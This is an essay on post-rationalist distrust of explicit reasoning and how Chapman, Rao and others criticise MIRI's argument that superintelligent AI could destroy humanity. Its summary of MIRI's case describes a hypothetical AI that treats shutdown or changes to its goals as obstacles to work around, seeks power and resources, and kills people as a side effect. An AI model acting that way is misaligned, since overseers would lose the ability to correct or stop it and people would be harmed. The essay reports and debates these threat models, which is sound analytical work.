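# Post-rationalist distrust of explicit reasoning and the argument that AI could destroy humanity

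## Rationalists, post-rationalists and the AI doom argument

The rationalist community is a loose network of writers and readers that grew up around the forum LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. It is mostly online but has a centre in Berkeley, California. The entry *Rationality community* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists among the community's interests Bayesian epistemology (treating beliefs as probabilities that evidence should shift), cognitive bias and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad). A rationalist here is a member of this community, and the word has little to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes.

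A post-rationalist is a writer who knows the rationalist project well, often from taking part in it, and thinks it overrates explicit reasoning. Explicit reasoning is written out as premises, steps and often numbers so that other people can check it. Rationalists have committed a great deal to one example, the AI doom argument, which is that AI far more capable than humans is likely to arrive, to have goals nobody intended, and to destroy or disempower humanity. Some post-rationalists applied their general criticism to that argument, and rationalists responded.

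### The rationalist project

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson launched the group blog Overcoming Bias. According to the EA Forum's page on LessWrong, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and seeded it with his essays from Overcoming Bias, in thematic series known as the Sequences. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name, joined soon afterwards. Around 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which became nearly as influential as LessWrong.

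Before writing his essays on rationality, Yudkowsky had spent several years trying to interest people in the problem of self-improving machines, with little success. He wrote the essays to teach the basics of clear thinking, which he had decided people needed before they could follow the argument. At the time, he hoped to build a safe self-improving AI himself. The institute he founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), currently wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. LessWrong, the forum he founded, also covered many topics besides AI. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) reports that no core topic made up more than 30% of the forum's posts in 2021, and that AI began to dominate only around April 2022.

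What rationalists mean by rationality is less forbidding than the word suggests. Yudkowsky (2009), in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, gives it two parts: epistemic rationality, which is systematically making one's beliefs more accurate, and instrumental rationality, which is systematically achieving what one values. Probability theory and decision theory serve as the standards. People in experiments, for instance, have rated "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz". That cannot be right, because every jazz-playing accountant is a jazz player. In symbols, P(A) ≥ P(A, B): the probability of one thing is never lower than the probability of that thing together with another. (The same rule governs any argument whose steps must all hold.)

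But Yudkowsky does not equate rationality with the formulas. He writes that the full mathematics is intractable for most real problems, and that nobody can calculate and obey it. A footnote adds that the standard covers urges, hunches and wordless intuitions as well as assertions. These remarks matter because post-rationalists often attack a doctrine that Yudkowsky disowned in 2009.

### How the split came about

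Most of the early material came from two blogs, Meaningness and Ribbonfarm. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, was writing Meaningness as an online book. He recommends what he calls meta-rationality, which his *In the Cells of the Eggplant* describes as using rational systems more effectively by examining how they relate to their surroundings. (Chapman uses "rationalism" to mean a theory of rationality that he considers inadequate, not the LessWrong community.) Ribbonfarm's leading writers were Venkatesh Rao and Sarah Perry.

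Accounts of the name's origin differ. Gordon Worley, in the talk *Postrationality an oral history*, traces the movement to a Berkeley house party in 2014 or 2015 and thinks he got his circle using the word. A commenter pointed out that Alexander's 2014 map of the blogs already featured Chapman and the Ribbonfarm writers. The commenter added that the blogger Darcey Riley had begun a series on postrationality that same year, crediting the term to Will Newsome or Steve Rayhawk. Worley replied that he had forgotten Riley's series and was not the best person to write an accurate history.

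Worley's account of the motive is more useful than his chronology. Many of his friends had taken courses at the Center for Applied Rationality, which members of the community founded in Berkeley in 2012 to teach their methods. The friends did not get better at reaching their goals and, in his words, "still kind of sucked". He and a few others formed a reading group to find out what was missing. They read *The Inner Game of Tennis*, the developmental psychologist Robert Kegan, a book on improvised theatre, and the websites Meaningness and Ribbonfarm. They concluded that rationalists could work out a plan on paper but lacked the practised, bodily skill of living by it.

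By the end of the 2010s the conversation had moved to Twitter, where participants jokingly called themselves "this part of Twitter", or TPOT. Tara Isabella Burton interviewed several of them for *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023). A former senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told her that the movement's focus on countable successes, such as how many students it had recruited into approved careers, seemed to leave out something profound. The political scientist James C. Scott calls a thing legible when someone has put it into a form that an outsider can read, count or audit. Scott was writing about states, which imposed fixed surnames and standard measures partly so that officials could tax people they had never met. Post-rationalists worry that rationalists do something similar to their own thinking, and so overlook whatever is hard to write down.

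Few people are comfortable with the label. Worley calls himself a post-rationalist but regrets having promoted the term, because it gives cover to people who never learned the formal tools and merely dislike them. In *a postrationalist syllabus*, eigenrobot accepts the label half in jest, as "a single minor postrationalist", after denying in the first line that postrationalism exists. The pseudonymous writer Zero H. P. Lovecraft, whom many in the scene follow, has rejected it, according to Burton. Other people consistently class Chapman and Rao as post-rationalists. Burton counts both among the movement's luminaries, and eigenrobot ranks Chapman's influence second only to Perry's. Worley regards meta-rationality and post-rationality as basically the same thing, but places Ribbonfarm among people who reached similar ideas from outside the rationalist movement. eigenrobot also includes Alexander's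 blog in the core canon, with the caveat that Alexander does not see himself as a post-rationalist.

Rationalists usually reply that if rationality means whatever gets people to the truth and to their goals, then anything in post-rationalism that works was already rationality. *Metarationality* (2017), a sympathetic introduction to Chapman's ideas, quotes a LessWrong commenter called Viliam, who dismissed the prefix "post-" as just a status claim, a way of saying "smarter than". Worley partly accepts the point about definitions, but argues that the typical rationalist is "secretly a logical positivist", someone who acts as though enough thought and mathematics could yield a complete description of the world from first principles, but denies believing this when asked.

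This is a claim about how people behave, and his evidence comes mostly from knowing a lot of them. He admits that making the argument sometimes requires psychologizing. He also did not measure whether post-rationality made him any better at winning. He rates his days at nine out of ten, up from three or four, and credits a good part of the improvement to Buddhism. It is hard to see how either side could convince the other at this level of generality, but the AI doom argument at least gives them something specific to disagree about.

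### The argument in six steps

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is a current statement by the argument's leading proponents. It opens with what the AI companies are trying to do and then defends five claims, which makes six steps in all:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build AI that can do anything a human can do, and will probably succeed within two decades unless someone stops them.
2. AI will not stay at the human level. It will soon become superintelligence, which substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science, economics and war.
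3. A superintelligence will very probably behave in a goal-oriented way, steering the world towards particular long-term outcomes and working around whatever gets in the way.
4. Its goals will very probably be the wrong ones, because developers have no reliable method for instilling the goals they intend.
5. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity.
6. Governments can still prevent this, by halting the development of superintelligence.

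MIRI supports step 2, the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, with evidence from narrower tasks and from hardware. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and getting ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips.

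The argument that AI will behave in a goal-oriented way does not assume that it will have human-like desires. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans when an opponent interferes but keeps the same aim. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as behaving this way, so anyone who builds an AI able to carry out large projects will also get this persistence. If so, an attempt to shut the system down or alter its goals is another obstacle for it to work around, and power and resources are useful for almost any goal it might have.

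The goals would be wrong, MIRI argues, because engineers can select for behaviour they like without knowing what produces it. They design a learning procedure, and the procedure produces a network whose workings they cannot read. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. This is only an analogy, and MIRI concedes that machine learning is much less random than natural selection. Step 4 also rests on the claim that some problems will not show up in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical attempt.

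The destruction of humanity in step 5 does not require the AI to be hostile. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in The Argument, summarizes their argument that most courses of action open to a superintelligence would kill people as a side effect, for example by using up the oxygen in the atmosphere or producing too much waste heat.

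The review identifies three premises that the book defends openly: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that did so, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. It also identifies two that the book barely defends: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The first of these two is step 3 on the list in different words, and the reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about it. MIRI's essay does argue for it, through the claim about long-horizon problems, but that claim depends heavily on the phrase "essentially the same thing".

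MIRI's research leadership would also put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. This is the judgment of a few people, given without a calculation. The same essay reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has estimated a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and, on another occasion, a risk of more than 50% with no time frame.

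### Three complaints

Post-rationalist criticism of this argument contains at least three separate complaints, and people on both sides run them together.

One complaint is that formal methods need judgment they cannot supply. Someone has to decide, without a formula, which possibilities to list, which facts bear on them and whether the method suits the case. Chapman writes about this problem. *Metarationality* shows that it arises even in mathematics: a working proof skips most of the logical steps, and the rules of logic do not determine which ones a student should write down. Applied to the doom argument, the complaint bears on how much confidence a chain of written steps can justify, and on the 90% in particular, but it does not show that any step is false.

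Rao makes a different complaint, that the argument's concepts are ill-defined. A person could trust formal reasoning completely and still say that "superintelligence" in step 2 or "goal" in step 3 is too vague to reason about. This is the most rationalist of the complaints, because a better definition would answer it. MIRI does offer definitions that critics can challenge.

The last claim is that tradition or intuition is the better guide. Tyler Alterman, who left the Centre for Effective Altruism and drifted into the post-rationalist scene, told Burton that intuition was "an incredibly powerful epistemic tool" that rationalists neglected as mystical. Perry's essay on ritual, which eigenrobot places first in the canon, develops a theory of how apparently irrational customs can be useful. This claim is much bolder than saying that formal methods need judgment. A mathematician can accept that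 proofs depend on taste without trusting her taste over a proof. Anyone who prefers intuition here needs to explain why it should be reliable about machines that nobody has yet encountered.

None of the complaints is a claim that AI is safe, and post-rationalists disagree about whether it is. Rao thinks the fear of superintelligence is confused. Chapman thinks AI is dangerous, whatever his view of the usual argument for that conclusion. Worley sees distrust of formal reasoning as a reason to worry. He writes that proving an AI is aligned with human flourishing would require formalizing many concepts that people ordinarily leave vague. The vagueness does no harm, he says, as long as everyone doing the formal work is human and shares the same assumptions, but an AI might not share them. On this view, the limits of explicit reasoning make step 4, the wrong goals, more likely.

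## David Chapman: formal reasoning depends on judgment it cannot supply

Chapman has argued at greater length than other writers that formal methods need judgment, mostly in *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, a book about thinking more effectively in technical work. Someone who had read only that book might not predict what he recommends in his separate book on AI, *Better without AI* (2023).

### Four words

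Chapman's argument depends on distinguishing four terms, which he defines in *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*. Rationality means systematic, formal methods of thinking and acting. Formality is a matter of degree. Mathematical logic is extremely formal, a chemistry manual is quite formal, and a to-do list is barely formal. Reasonableness is informal thinking that makes sense and will probably work, such as taking a grocer's word that one kind of eggplant can replace another. Meta-rationality is the informal reasoning used to choose methods, adapt them to the case and work out how to apply them. Rationalism is any belief system that exaggerates what formal methods can do, usually by promising some guarantee of correctness.

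To show where exaggeration begins, he ranks seven claims from weak to strong. He endorses the mild ones, that it is better to be rational than irrational and that systematic methods often work and deserve use when appropriate. He rejects the claim that rationality is sufficient for every purpose, and he rejects three stronger claims as well: that some criterion defines rationality and people should conform to it as nearly as they can, that certain methods meet the criterion and people should use them whenever possible, and that one master method guarantees the best result. (In between is "rationality is always good", which he thinks true by definition if "rationality" just means thinking and acting well.)

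Chapman calls formal rationality "hugely valuable" and tells readers to use it often, but he argues that rationalism fails technically, on its own terms. He takes no position on the Romantic critique, the objection that rationalism neglects emotion, beauty and spirit. He also doesn't offer gut feeling as a replacement. He writes that informal judgment is unreliable and leads to conflict when people get different answers. In a chapter of Meaningness on probability, he adds that it is famously bad at estimating how confident to be in a belief. His position therefore doesn't support ignoring the argument that AI could destroy humanity because it feels wrong.

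### What the formula leaves out

A die gives the simplest example of judgment that a formal method cannot supply. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, Chapman discusses P(3) = 1/6, a common statement that he considers legitimate. But 3 is only a number, and numbers do not have probabilities. The statement has meaning because a person has connected it to a particular die, can roll that die so that it lands unpredictably, and can count the spots. Someone who found the formula in a notebook and applied it to a twenty-sided die would make bad bets, and checking the formula would not reveal the mistake.

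Dice are also unusually clear-cut objects. Most things are what Chapman calls nebulous, meaning that their boundaries and categories are indefinite. *Rationalism's responses to trouble* distinguishes nebulosity from two problems that people confuse with it. Vagueness is a problem of language that a better definition can reduce, and uncertainty is a lack of information that more data can reduce. Neither remedy removes nebulosity, because it is in the world itself. For example, suppose someone asks whether there is water in a refrigerator that contains only an eggplant. A thirsty person should say no, but a biologist with a sample that moisture would ruin might say yes, because the eggplant gives off vapour. Neither answer is arbitrary, but nobody can choose between them without knowing why the question came up.

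This is also a problem for probabilities, because the mathematics requires each statement to be definitely true or definitely false. Chapman mocks the result with a table of beliefs that gives "Alain is bald" a confidence of 0.7384261. Baldness comes in degrees, so it is unclear what the number expresses confidence in.

Yudkowsky and Soares deal with indefinite categories in the usual rationalist way, by making the words more precise. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the website for their book, they write that the answer could be yes or no depending on what the question means, and that they usually avoid the phrase "human-level intelligence" because it could reasonably mean several things. This reduces the vagueness, but on Chapman's account some indefiniteness would remain in the machines themselves, which might be far better than people at one task and oddly poor at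 the next. That matters less if the gap between machines and people is large, because a machine far more capable than people could be dangerous even if no one had settled where human-level intelligence begins.

### The rowboat

Chapman's two main probability examples are in *The probability of green cheese*. One, which he takes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, is about crossing a river in a rowboat. A rowboat will usually get someone across, so suppose we give that a probability of 0.9. Probability theory starts from a specified set of outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1, so we need to know what might fill the other 0.1. An oar could be missing (perhaps 0.01), the boat could have a hole (about as likely), or the rower could have a broken arm (perhaps 0.001). Chapman goes on to electric eels, an Ebola epidemic and an invasion of space aliens.

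These numbers are close to meaningless, but that is not his main objection. The list has no end. If the listed failures have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and no two of them happen together, then

P(crossing) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) − P(something else).

The first three failures come to 0.021. If the chance of crossing really is 0.9, everything not yet on the list must account for the remaining 0.079, nearly four times as much as everything on it. Anyone who stops listing early and forgets the last term will think the boat safer than it is. Anyone who keeps going, and gives each new disaster a modest number, will eventually pass a total of 1, which is impossible. (It is possible to avoid this by making the numbers shrink fast enough, but Chapman points out that nothing would justify those particular numbers.)

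The sensible course is to add "something else happens" to the list of outcomes, guess its probability and treat the list as complete. Chapman calls this a small-world idealization, a term he credits to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of statistical theory. He accepts this step because nobody can apply probability to ordinary objects without it. But the "something else" entry is in effect a crude model of the rest of the universe, and somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. Savage suggested that choosing a small world might be "a matter of judgement and experience" that no complete set of principles could capture.

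Chapman allows that a track record can make it unnecessary to list everything that could go wrong. A ferryman who has attempted a thousand crossings and failed on twenty can estimate his risk from those numbers. The estimate already includes causes of failure he would never have thought of, at least for as long as the river stays much the same. The endless list is therefore a serious problem mainly where there is no track record, as with building superintelligence.

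### Green cheese

The second example has plenty of data. An astronomer gets an email from a colleague on another continent, who has seen some kind of explosion in a tiny lunar crater and asks her to look. She points her telescope at it. A spectrometer measures how much light the crater reflects at each wavelength, and its software compares the result with a large database of carefully measured materials. The software reports "green cheese, with probability 0.9837".

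Nobody would believe this, and Chapman asks why. Perhaps the cleaner dropped a crumb from a cheese sandwich on a lens. Then the astronomer remembers that it is April Fools' Day, so someone on her team could have altered the software and got the foreign colleague to join in. Next she remembers a radio interview in which a spokesperson for the Chinese space agency promised Western scientists a "special surprise", and she wonders whether the agency set off a cheese bomb in the crater as a joke. The figure of 0.9837 stays the same throughout. It holds only if nothing unusual happened between the crater and the screen, and her opinion keeps changing as she thinks of unusual things that might have.

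A Bayesian has a good reply to much of this. The software's figure measures how well the light matches cheese compared with the other materials in a database. The probability that the crater really contains cheese also depends on how likely that was beforehand. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the prior chance was one in a billion, that real cheese would certainly produce the reading, and that a false reading has a chance of one in a million. Bayes' theorem then gives

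P(cheese | reading) ≈ 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.001.

April Fools' Day raises the chance of a false reading, the radio interview raises the prior, and the formula can handle both, so the example does not show that probability theory gives the wrong answer. But a person who knew about cleaners and colleagues had to think of the crumb, the date and the interview before she could include them in a calculation. The Bayesian reply does not refute this part of Chapman's lesson, which is enough for his purpose.

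Chapman advises people to look at what an idealization leaves out, ask whether leaving it out is sensible in the particular case, and check conclusions against reality often. The last piece of advice is hard to follow when the conclusion is human extinction. He considers six claims in favor of probabilistic methods and accepts only the weakest, that they are extremely valuable in some situations. He still thinks everyone should know how to use them.

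### Which steps of the doom argument need a complete list

Chapman does not apply this test to the six steps of the AI doom argument, so the judgments that follow are not his.

Much of the argument is too informal for Chapman's criticism to apply directly. MIRI supports it with analogies, engineering facts and claims about what developers do not know how to do. Most of this is what Chapman calls reasonableness. Soares's short version on the podcast Clearer Thinking contains no numbers.

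The argument relies on small worlds where it uses words like "probably" and "most". The two-decade forecast in step 1 requires a view about everything that could delay the AI companies, such as a war, a financial crash or a method that stops improving. Part of step 2 is safer, because transistors switch faster than neurons fire whatever else happens, but the claim that superintelligence will follow *soon* is another forecast. Step 3, that a superintelligence would behave in a goal-oriented way, is mostly a claim about what solving hard problems involves, so a longer list of outcomes would not affect it much.

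Steps 4 and 5 depend most on judgment. To say that a superintelligence would very probably have the wrong goals, or that most of the actions open to it would kill people, we need some idea of the whole range of goals or actions, and of how training would select among them. Nobody has written out either range. Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that all existing plans will fail has a related gap, because it doesn't cover plans that nobody has thought of yet. They partly answer this by arguing that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt and so cannot count on learning from failures.

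Unlisted possibilities do not necessarily make doom less likely. In the rowboat example they made things worse, because a safe crossing needed everything to go right. People disagree about which outcome needs everything to go right with AI, so they can accept everything Chapman says about lists and still disagree about AI. Surprises will mostly reduce the risk if catastrophe requires a particular sequence of developments, but mostly increase it if survival requires developers to anticipate every way a powerful system could fail. MIRI believes something close to the latter. A company that tests its model for forty known dangers and then declares it safe has also made a small-world idealization.

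Some people respond to the doom argument as the astronomer first responded to the spectrometer. They find the conclusion absurd and infer that there was a mistake in reaching it. Her inference was reasonable because people know a great deal about what the moon is made of, but they have no comparable knowledge of superintelligence. Even in her case, the absurd conclusion was possible again by the end of the story, because of something she had not considered at the start.

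MIRI puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" but gave no calculation with that figure, so there is no particular list to fault. Chapman would object that probability theory requires a definite figure, when people often have no clue, or can honestly say only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.8. MIRI's phrase does describe a range, but a narrow one for a subject with no track record. Chapman offers no better formalism. He says, while disclaiming expertise, that the mathematical systems designed for this kind of ignorance seem to have few or no successful applications.

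### Better without AI

Chapman writes at the start of *Better without AI* that AI might end the world, but is more likely to destroy people's ability to make sense of the world and therefore to act in it.

Chapman disagrees with AI safety researchers largely about what to focus on. Superintelligence should scare people only to the extent that it grants superpowers, according to the summary in Fluidity's *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023), an audiobook version of one chapter. The best strategy may be to protect against specific harms from specific plausible powers. He complains that writers on AI risk take these powers for granted, rarely examining how a superintelligence would get them and never in detail.

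That is too strong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* to the subject, which an online reading group covered in *Superintelligence 8: Cognitive superpowers*. Proponents also reply that detail is too much to ask for, since a beginner can be sure that a chess program will beat her without being able to say how. This comparison helps them less than it seems to, because the rules of chess specify every legal move and define winning. Outside chess there is no such list, so a superintelligence might have options that nobody has imagined, but it might also meet obstacles that nobody has imagined. We can't learn from the chess program how these balance out.

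Chapman also attacks a comparison that people often use in place of the missing detail. According to this comparison, humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans should be more powerful still. He replies that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not happen because people were born cleverer. He says it is mainly unknown how much intelligence contributes to science and technology.

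Chapman dates the change too late. People had settled Australia and the Americas long before the date he gives, while chimpanzees never left Africa. More seriously, chimpanzees did not accumulate a culture like ours over the same period, so some innate difference was presumably necessary, even if it was not sufficient. And unlike early humans, an AI would have our libraries from the beginning, and perhaps our factories and bank accounts. Still, the argument substantially weakens the idea that power follows automatically from intelligence. If human power came from accumulated knowledge, tools and cooperation, we need to know how quickly an AI could acquire them and who could stop it, which is roughly what Chapman wants people to study.

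Chapman focuses mostly on disasters that fall short of extinction but are worse than ones that kill only a few million people. He thinks people neglect this middle ground between AI ethics, which deals with harms like unfair categorization, and AI safety, which deals with the end of humanity. In one scenario, AI systems that companies have tuned to hold people's attention provoke enough political conflict to start a world war. This scenario doesn't require superintelligence, and he argues that current AI is potentially apocalyptic without further technical development.

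Chapman concludes that we should shut AI down unless someone can find a specific beneficial path and gain some confidence in taking it. His policy is close to MIRI's, though he bases it on our ignorance and MIRI relies on a confident prediction. He dismisses the question of when superintelligence will arrive because, he says, nobody has a coherent description of it. He also thinks a prediction would not be useful, because an AI apocalypse is possible and people should try to avert it regardless.

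The mere possibility of an AI disaster is not enough to justify worrying about one. An invasion of space aliens is also possible, and people in rowboats don't prepare for it. Chapman has to judge that AI is a more serious possibility than the aliens, and that takes something like a rough probability, even if he would rather not write it down. He does give reasons for such a judgment. AI systems seem startlingly powerful, nobody understands how they work, and people have come up with a few dozen reasonably detailed scenarios that end badly and none that end well. But this is a finite list of outcomes, and by his own account it must be incomplete. It works better as an argument about who should have to justify themselves before going ahead than as evidence of what will happen.

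LessWrong readers who discussed the book were friendlier than the history of this dispute might suggest. One agreed with Chapman that the familiar extinction scenario, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, solves physics and releases deadly nanomachines, requires many leaps. The reader was not convinced by the usual defence that nanomachines are just an example and a more plausible technology would do. The best substitute proposed was an extremely dangerous virus, and the reader doubted that even this would kill everyone. The reader also thought Chapman too quick to dismiss theoretical work on alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend), but liked his proposal to treat generated content as a consumer hazard. Another reader was not fully convinced, but had moved fairly strongly towards Chapman's view. A third flatly disagreed that there are no good scenarios.

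### Laws and tools

Rationalists have mostly replied to Chapman's general criticism, as distinct from the book, that they already knew it, and Yudkowsky's caveats of 2009 support this. Viliam, the LessWrong commenter who objected to the prefix "post-", was willing to count meta-rationality as one more useful tool in a large collection, in a comment that *Metarationality* quotes. The fullest reply is Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018).

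Yudkowsky starts from a Twitter exchange. Chapman had described rationalism as a claim to have "one weird trick" that guarantees an optimal result. Julia Galef, a rationalist writer, answered that there is one correct model in theory, but no single rule can approximate it in practice. She said people can look for collections of tricks that seem to bring them closer to it. Chapman conceded that the distinction between an ideal standard and practical advice might be key. He suggested that the real disagreement might be over whether it is good to have a standard that nobody can meet, even in principle.

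Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to a maze. Every maze that has a way through has a shortest path, even though a person standing at a junction cannot simply choose it. She may do better to keep her left hand on the wall, a rule that works when walls connect the entrance to the exit. Even if the owner truthfully tells her that the shortest path goes right, she may still be wise to go left, because breaking the rule once can leave her circling an isolated block of walls forever. The rule is a tool that she should judge by how well it suits her situation, but the shortest path exists whichever rule she follows. Because she knows it exists, she knows that improvement is possible, and she might write a phone app that maps the maze as she goes.

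He thinks probability theory is like the shortest path. It limits how well any method can do, including methods that don't explicitly use probability, just as thermodynamics limits every engine to the efficiency of the ideal Carnot cycle. That limit applies even though nobody can build a Carnot engine. He concedes to his critics that some people mistake their favourite recipe for the ideal. They send a wheelchair user up the stairs because it is the "best path", or they bankrupt their firm by assuming that mortgage defaults follow a convenient distribution. He says such people need a lecture on the value of a varied toolbox, but not everyone does.

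Scott Alexander made a more optimistic point in an exchange with Chapman, also in *Metarationality*. He imagined someone telling Archimedes not to bother with mathematical physics because people can judge by eye where a thrown object will land. The advice would have been sound at the time, but mathematics gradually took over tasks that once depended on trained instinct. Alexander thinks the same could happen with thinking itself, and that it is worth trying as long as nobody claims to have finished. Chapman replied that he would love a tidy system for how to think, but strongly believes that none exists and that pursuing one distracts people from finding useful, untidy heuristics.

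### How much of this is about the word "rational"

Much of the disagreement between Chapman and Yudkowsky is about the word "rationality". Chapman reserves it for systematic methods, roughly rules that could be printed in a book and consciously followed. Yudkowsky applies it to whatever systematically produces accurate beliefs and achieves goals. Both would want an astronomer to doubt her spectrometer if it were April Fools' Day, but Chapman would call her doubt reasonable and Yudkowsky would call it rational.

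Chapman disagrees in substance with Galef and Yudkowsky about one of the seven claims he lists, that some criterion defines rationality and people should get as close to it as they can. They believe something very like this, and he rejects it. LessWrong's tag page *Law-Thinking* makes the same distinction. It describes a toolbox-thinker as someone who may use Bayes' theorem whenever it seems warranted, without treating it as the standard for judging other methods.

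Yudkowsky and Chapman disagree about whether keeping the ideal in view helps people or misleads them. This is an empirical question, and neither has much evidence. Yudkowsky offers the imaginary phone app. Chapman cites the replication crisis, in which many published scientific findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the work. He blames the crisis on the misuse of rational methods, but much of that misuse involved conventional significance tests, which Bayesians have long criticized, so the crisis is weak evidence against rationalists in particular.

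Another dispute is whether the ideal still means anything when nobody can list the possibilities. The maze does not help here, because it is another small world, with fixed walls and a definite measure of distance. Rationalists can point to Solomonoff induction, a procedure for arriving at true beliefs that is optimal in theory but impossible to use directly. Chapman calls it a ruse. He says that when critics object that a probability calculation depends on arbitrary choices in setting up the problem, probabilists propose to try every possibility in parallel, and when critics object that nobody can do that, probabilists reply that it is still correct in principle.

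Yudkowsky's comparison with the Carnot cycle is the best answer to this, since engineers do learn from an engine that nobody can build. But they can also calculate how far a real engine falls short of it. The limit on efficiency is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, where T_cold and T_hot are the absolute temperatures between which the engine runs, and an engineer can measure both of them along with the engine's output. Nobody can calculate how far a 90% chance of extinction is from the estimate an ideal reasoner would give with the same evidence. That estimate could be 99% or 2%, and neither MIRI nor its critics can find out which.

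## Venkatesh Rao: the argument rests on ill-defined concepts

In his 2022 essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao argues that people who fear superintelligence have not yet said anything definite enough to be wrong. He finds the indefiniteness in their words, whereas Chapman finds it in things themselves. Rao classes their fear with the fear of ghosts and of hell.

### What Rao is afraid of

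Rao does worry about some dangers from AI. Drones could kill more efficiently than missiles, a program could misread X-rays, a bad software update could disable a whole fleet of Teslas and cause pile-ups, and trading algorithms could lose billions. He calls these normal engineering risks. They are hard but familiar problems, and he thinks ordinary risk management can deal with them.

Rao's examples of normal risks include nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world. Someone could therefore agree with him that AI is a normal engineering risk and still think it might kill everyone.

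Rao rejects the idea that AI calls for a special kind of fear that bridges and bombs don't. He blames this fear on "hyperanthropomorphic projection", or crediting AI with "super" versions of traits that people see in themselves but have never properly defined. The traits he lists are sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he calls most talk about them philosophical nonsense, or sentences that are grammatical and easy to read but have no definite meaning.

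Rao allows that the words point to something real, as "dark matter" probably does, and that some philosophers use them carefully in narrower senses. He compares popular discussion of AI to an old sea chart with dragons drawn on it. A sailor who brings a spear to fight the dragons may find it useful against a shark, but the spell he cast on the spear doesn't help.

### The bus schedule

Rao then considers the step from ordinary intelligence to superintelligence, and thinks that nobody can infer a general trait from a trend in a measure such as how many moves ahead a player thinks. Thinking two moves ahead in a game is part of being intelligent, and a program that thinks thirty moves ahead seems to have more of the same thing. People extend the trend to imagine a superintelligence, and then take AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that MIRI cites, as proof that the idea is coherent. But "moves ahead"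 makes sense as a measure because Go is a closed world, in which nothing exists beyond the board.

His counterexample is a printed bus schedule, which arguably "thinks" a thousand moves ahead before it repeats. Anyone who cannot memorize the schedule would have to admit that it is smarter than they are. He adds that he is not trying to be cute.

This argument works well against anyone who measures intelligence by look-ahead, but less well when applied to the Go program. A LessWrong reader pointed out that if road works started on Monday and the buses took a diversion, the schedule would be wrong and could not correct itself. A Go program, by contrast, responds to whatever its opponent plays. If coping with surprises is what matters, look-ahead was a poor proxy for it, but there may still be something real to measure. Another reader asked why a machine that could beat everyone at chess could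 never do the same at politics or war. Rao's remark about closed worlds partly answers this, but it only shows that success at chess doesn't guarantee success at politics.

Rao has a similar complaint about goals. People use "intention" for a thermostat, for an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips, and for a godlike mind with aims too complex to follow. The word is clear for the thermostat, which you align with your intentions by setting it to 68°F. He thinks writers on AI risk treat the word as equally clear in the other cases without justifying it. MIRI's chess example, Stockfish, falls somewhere between these cases, since anyone can check that it keeps pursuing the same aim without having to decide whether it wants anything.

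### Two conditions for a special fear

Having dismissed the usual argument, Rao tries to build a better one. He says a special fear of some AI would be coherent only if the AI met two conditions:

- There is something it is like to be the AI.
- Its experience is "an enhanced entanglement with reality relative to our own".

The wording of the first condition comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat, not what a person would feel with wings and sonar. The second means, roughly, that the AI's experience gives it a better grasp of the world than people have, in intelligence or some other respect. Rao complains that people skip the first condition and debate nearly always the second.

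Rao allows that a computer might have experience. Suppose someone replaced a salamander's brain cells one at a time with silicon circuits that did the same jobs. Rao sees no good reason why the salamander's experience must disappear, or why it must survive. He doubts that computation is enough for a mind but grants it for the sake of argument. He chose a salamander because it is not clever, and he thinks whether a creature has experience has little or nothing to do with its intelligence. He then asks for some reason to credit GPT-3 or DALL-E 2, then-new generators of text and images, with even a salamander's experience.

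He thinks there is none, because of what they learned from. A baby starts out in what William James called a "blooming, buzzing confusion" and gradually sorts it into self and world, which it can do because the world has structure. Things within reach are solid and three-dimensional, things further off change predictably as the baby moves, and distant mountains look almost flat. Text and pictures scraped from the internet are not about anything the way a baby's visual field is about the room. Rao thinks a system trained on them has, at best, something like a dream, with a sense of time but not of space or its own body. Such a system might be dangerous, but he compares the danger to that of a psychotic person attacking someone with a brick.

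To do better, an AI would need what Rao calls worldlike experience, and he suggests that situatedness and embodiment would help it get that. Situatedness means having a particular place in space and time, with a boundary between the AI and everything else. Embodiment means being made of matter that the AI cares about and tries to protect or extend. A robot could have both. Someone wearing a headset could see through its cameras, and damage to its body could register as something like pain.

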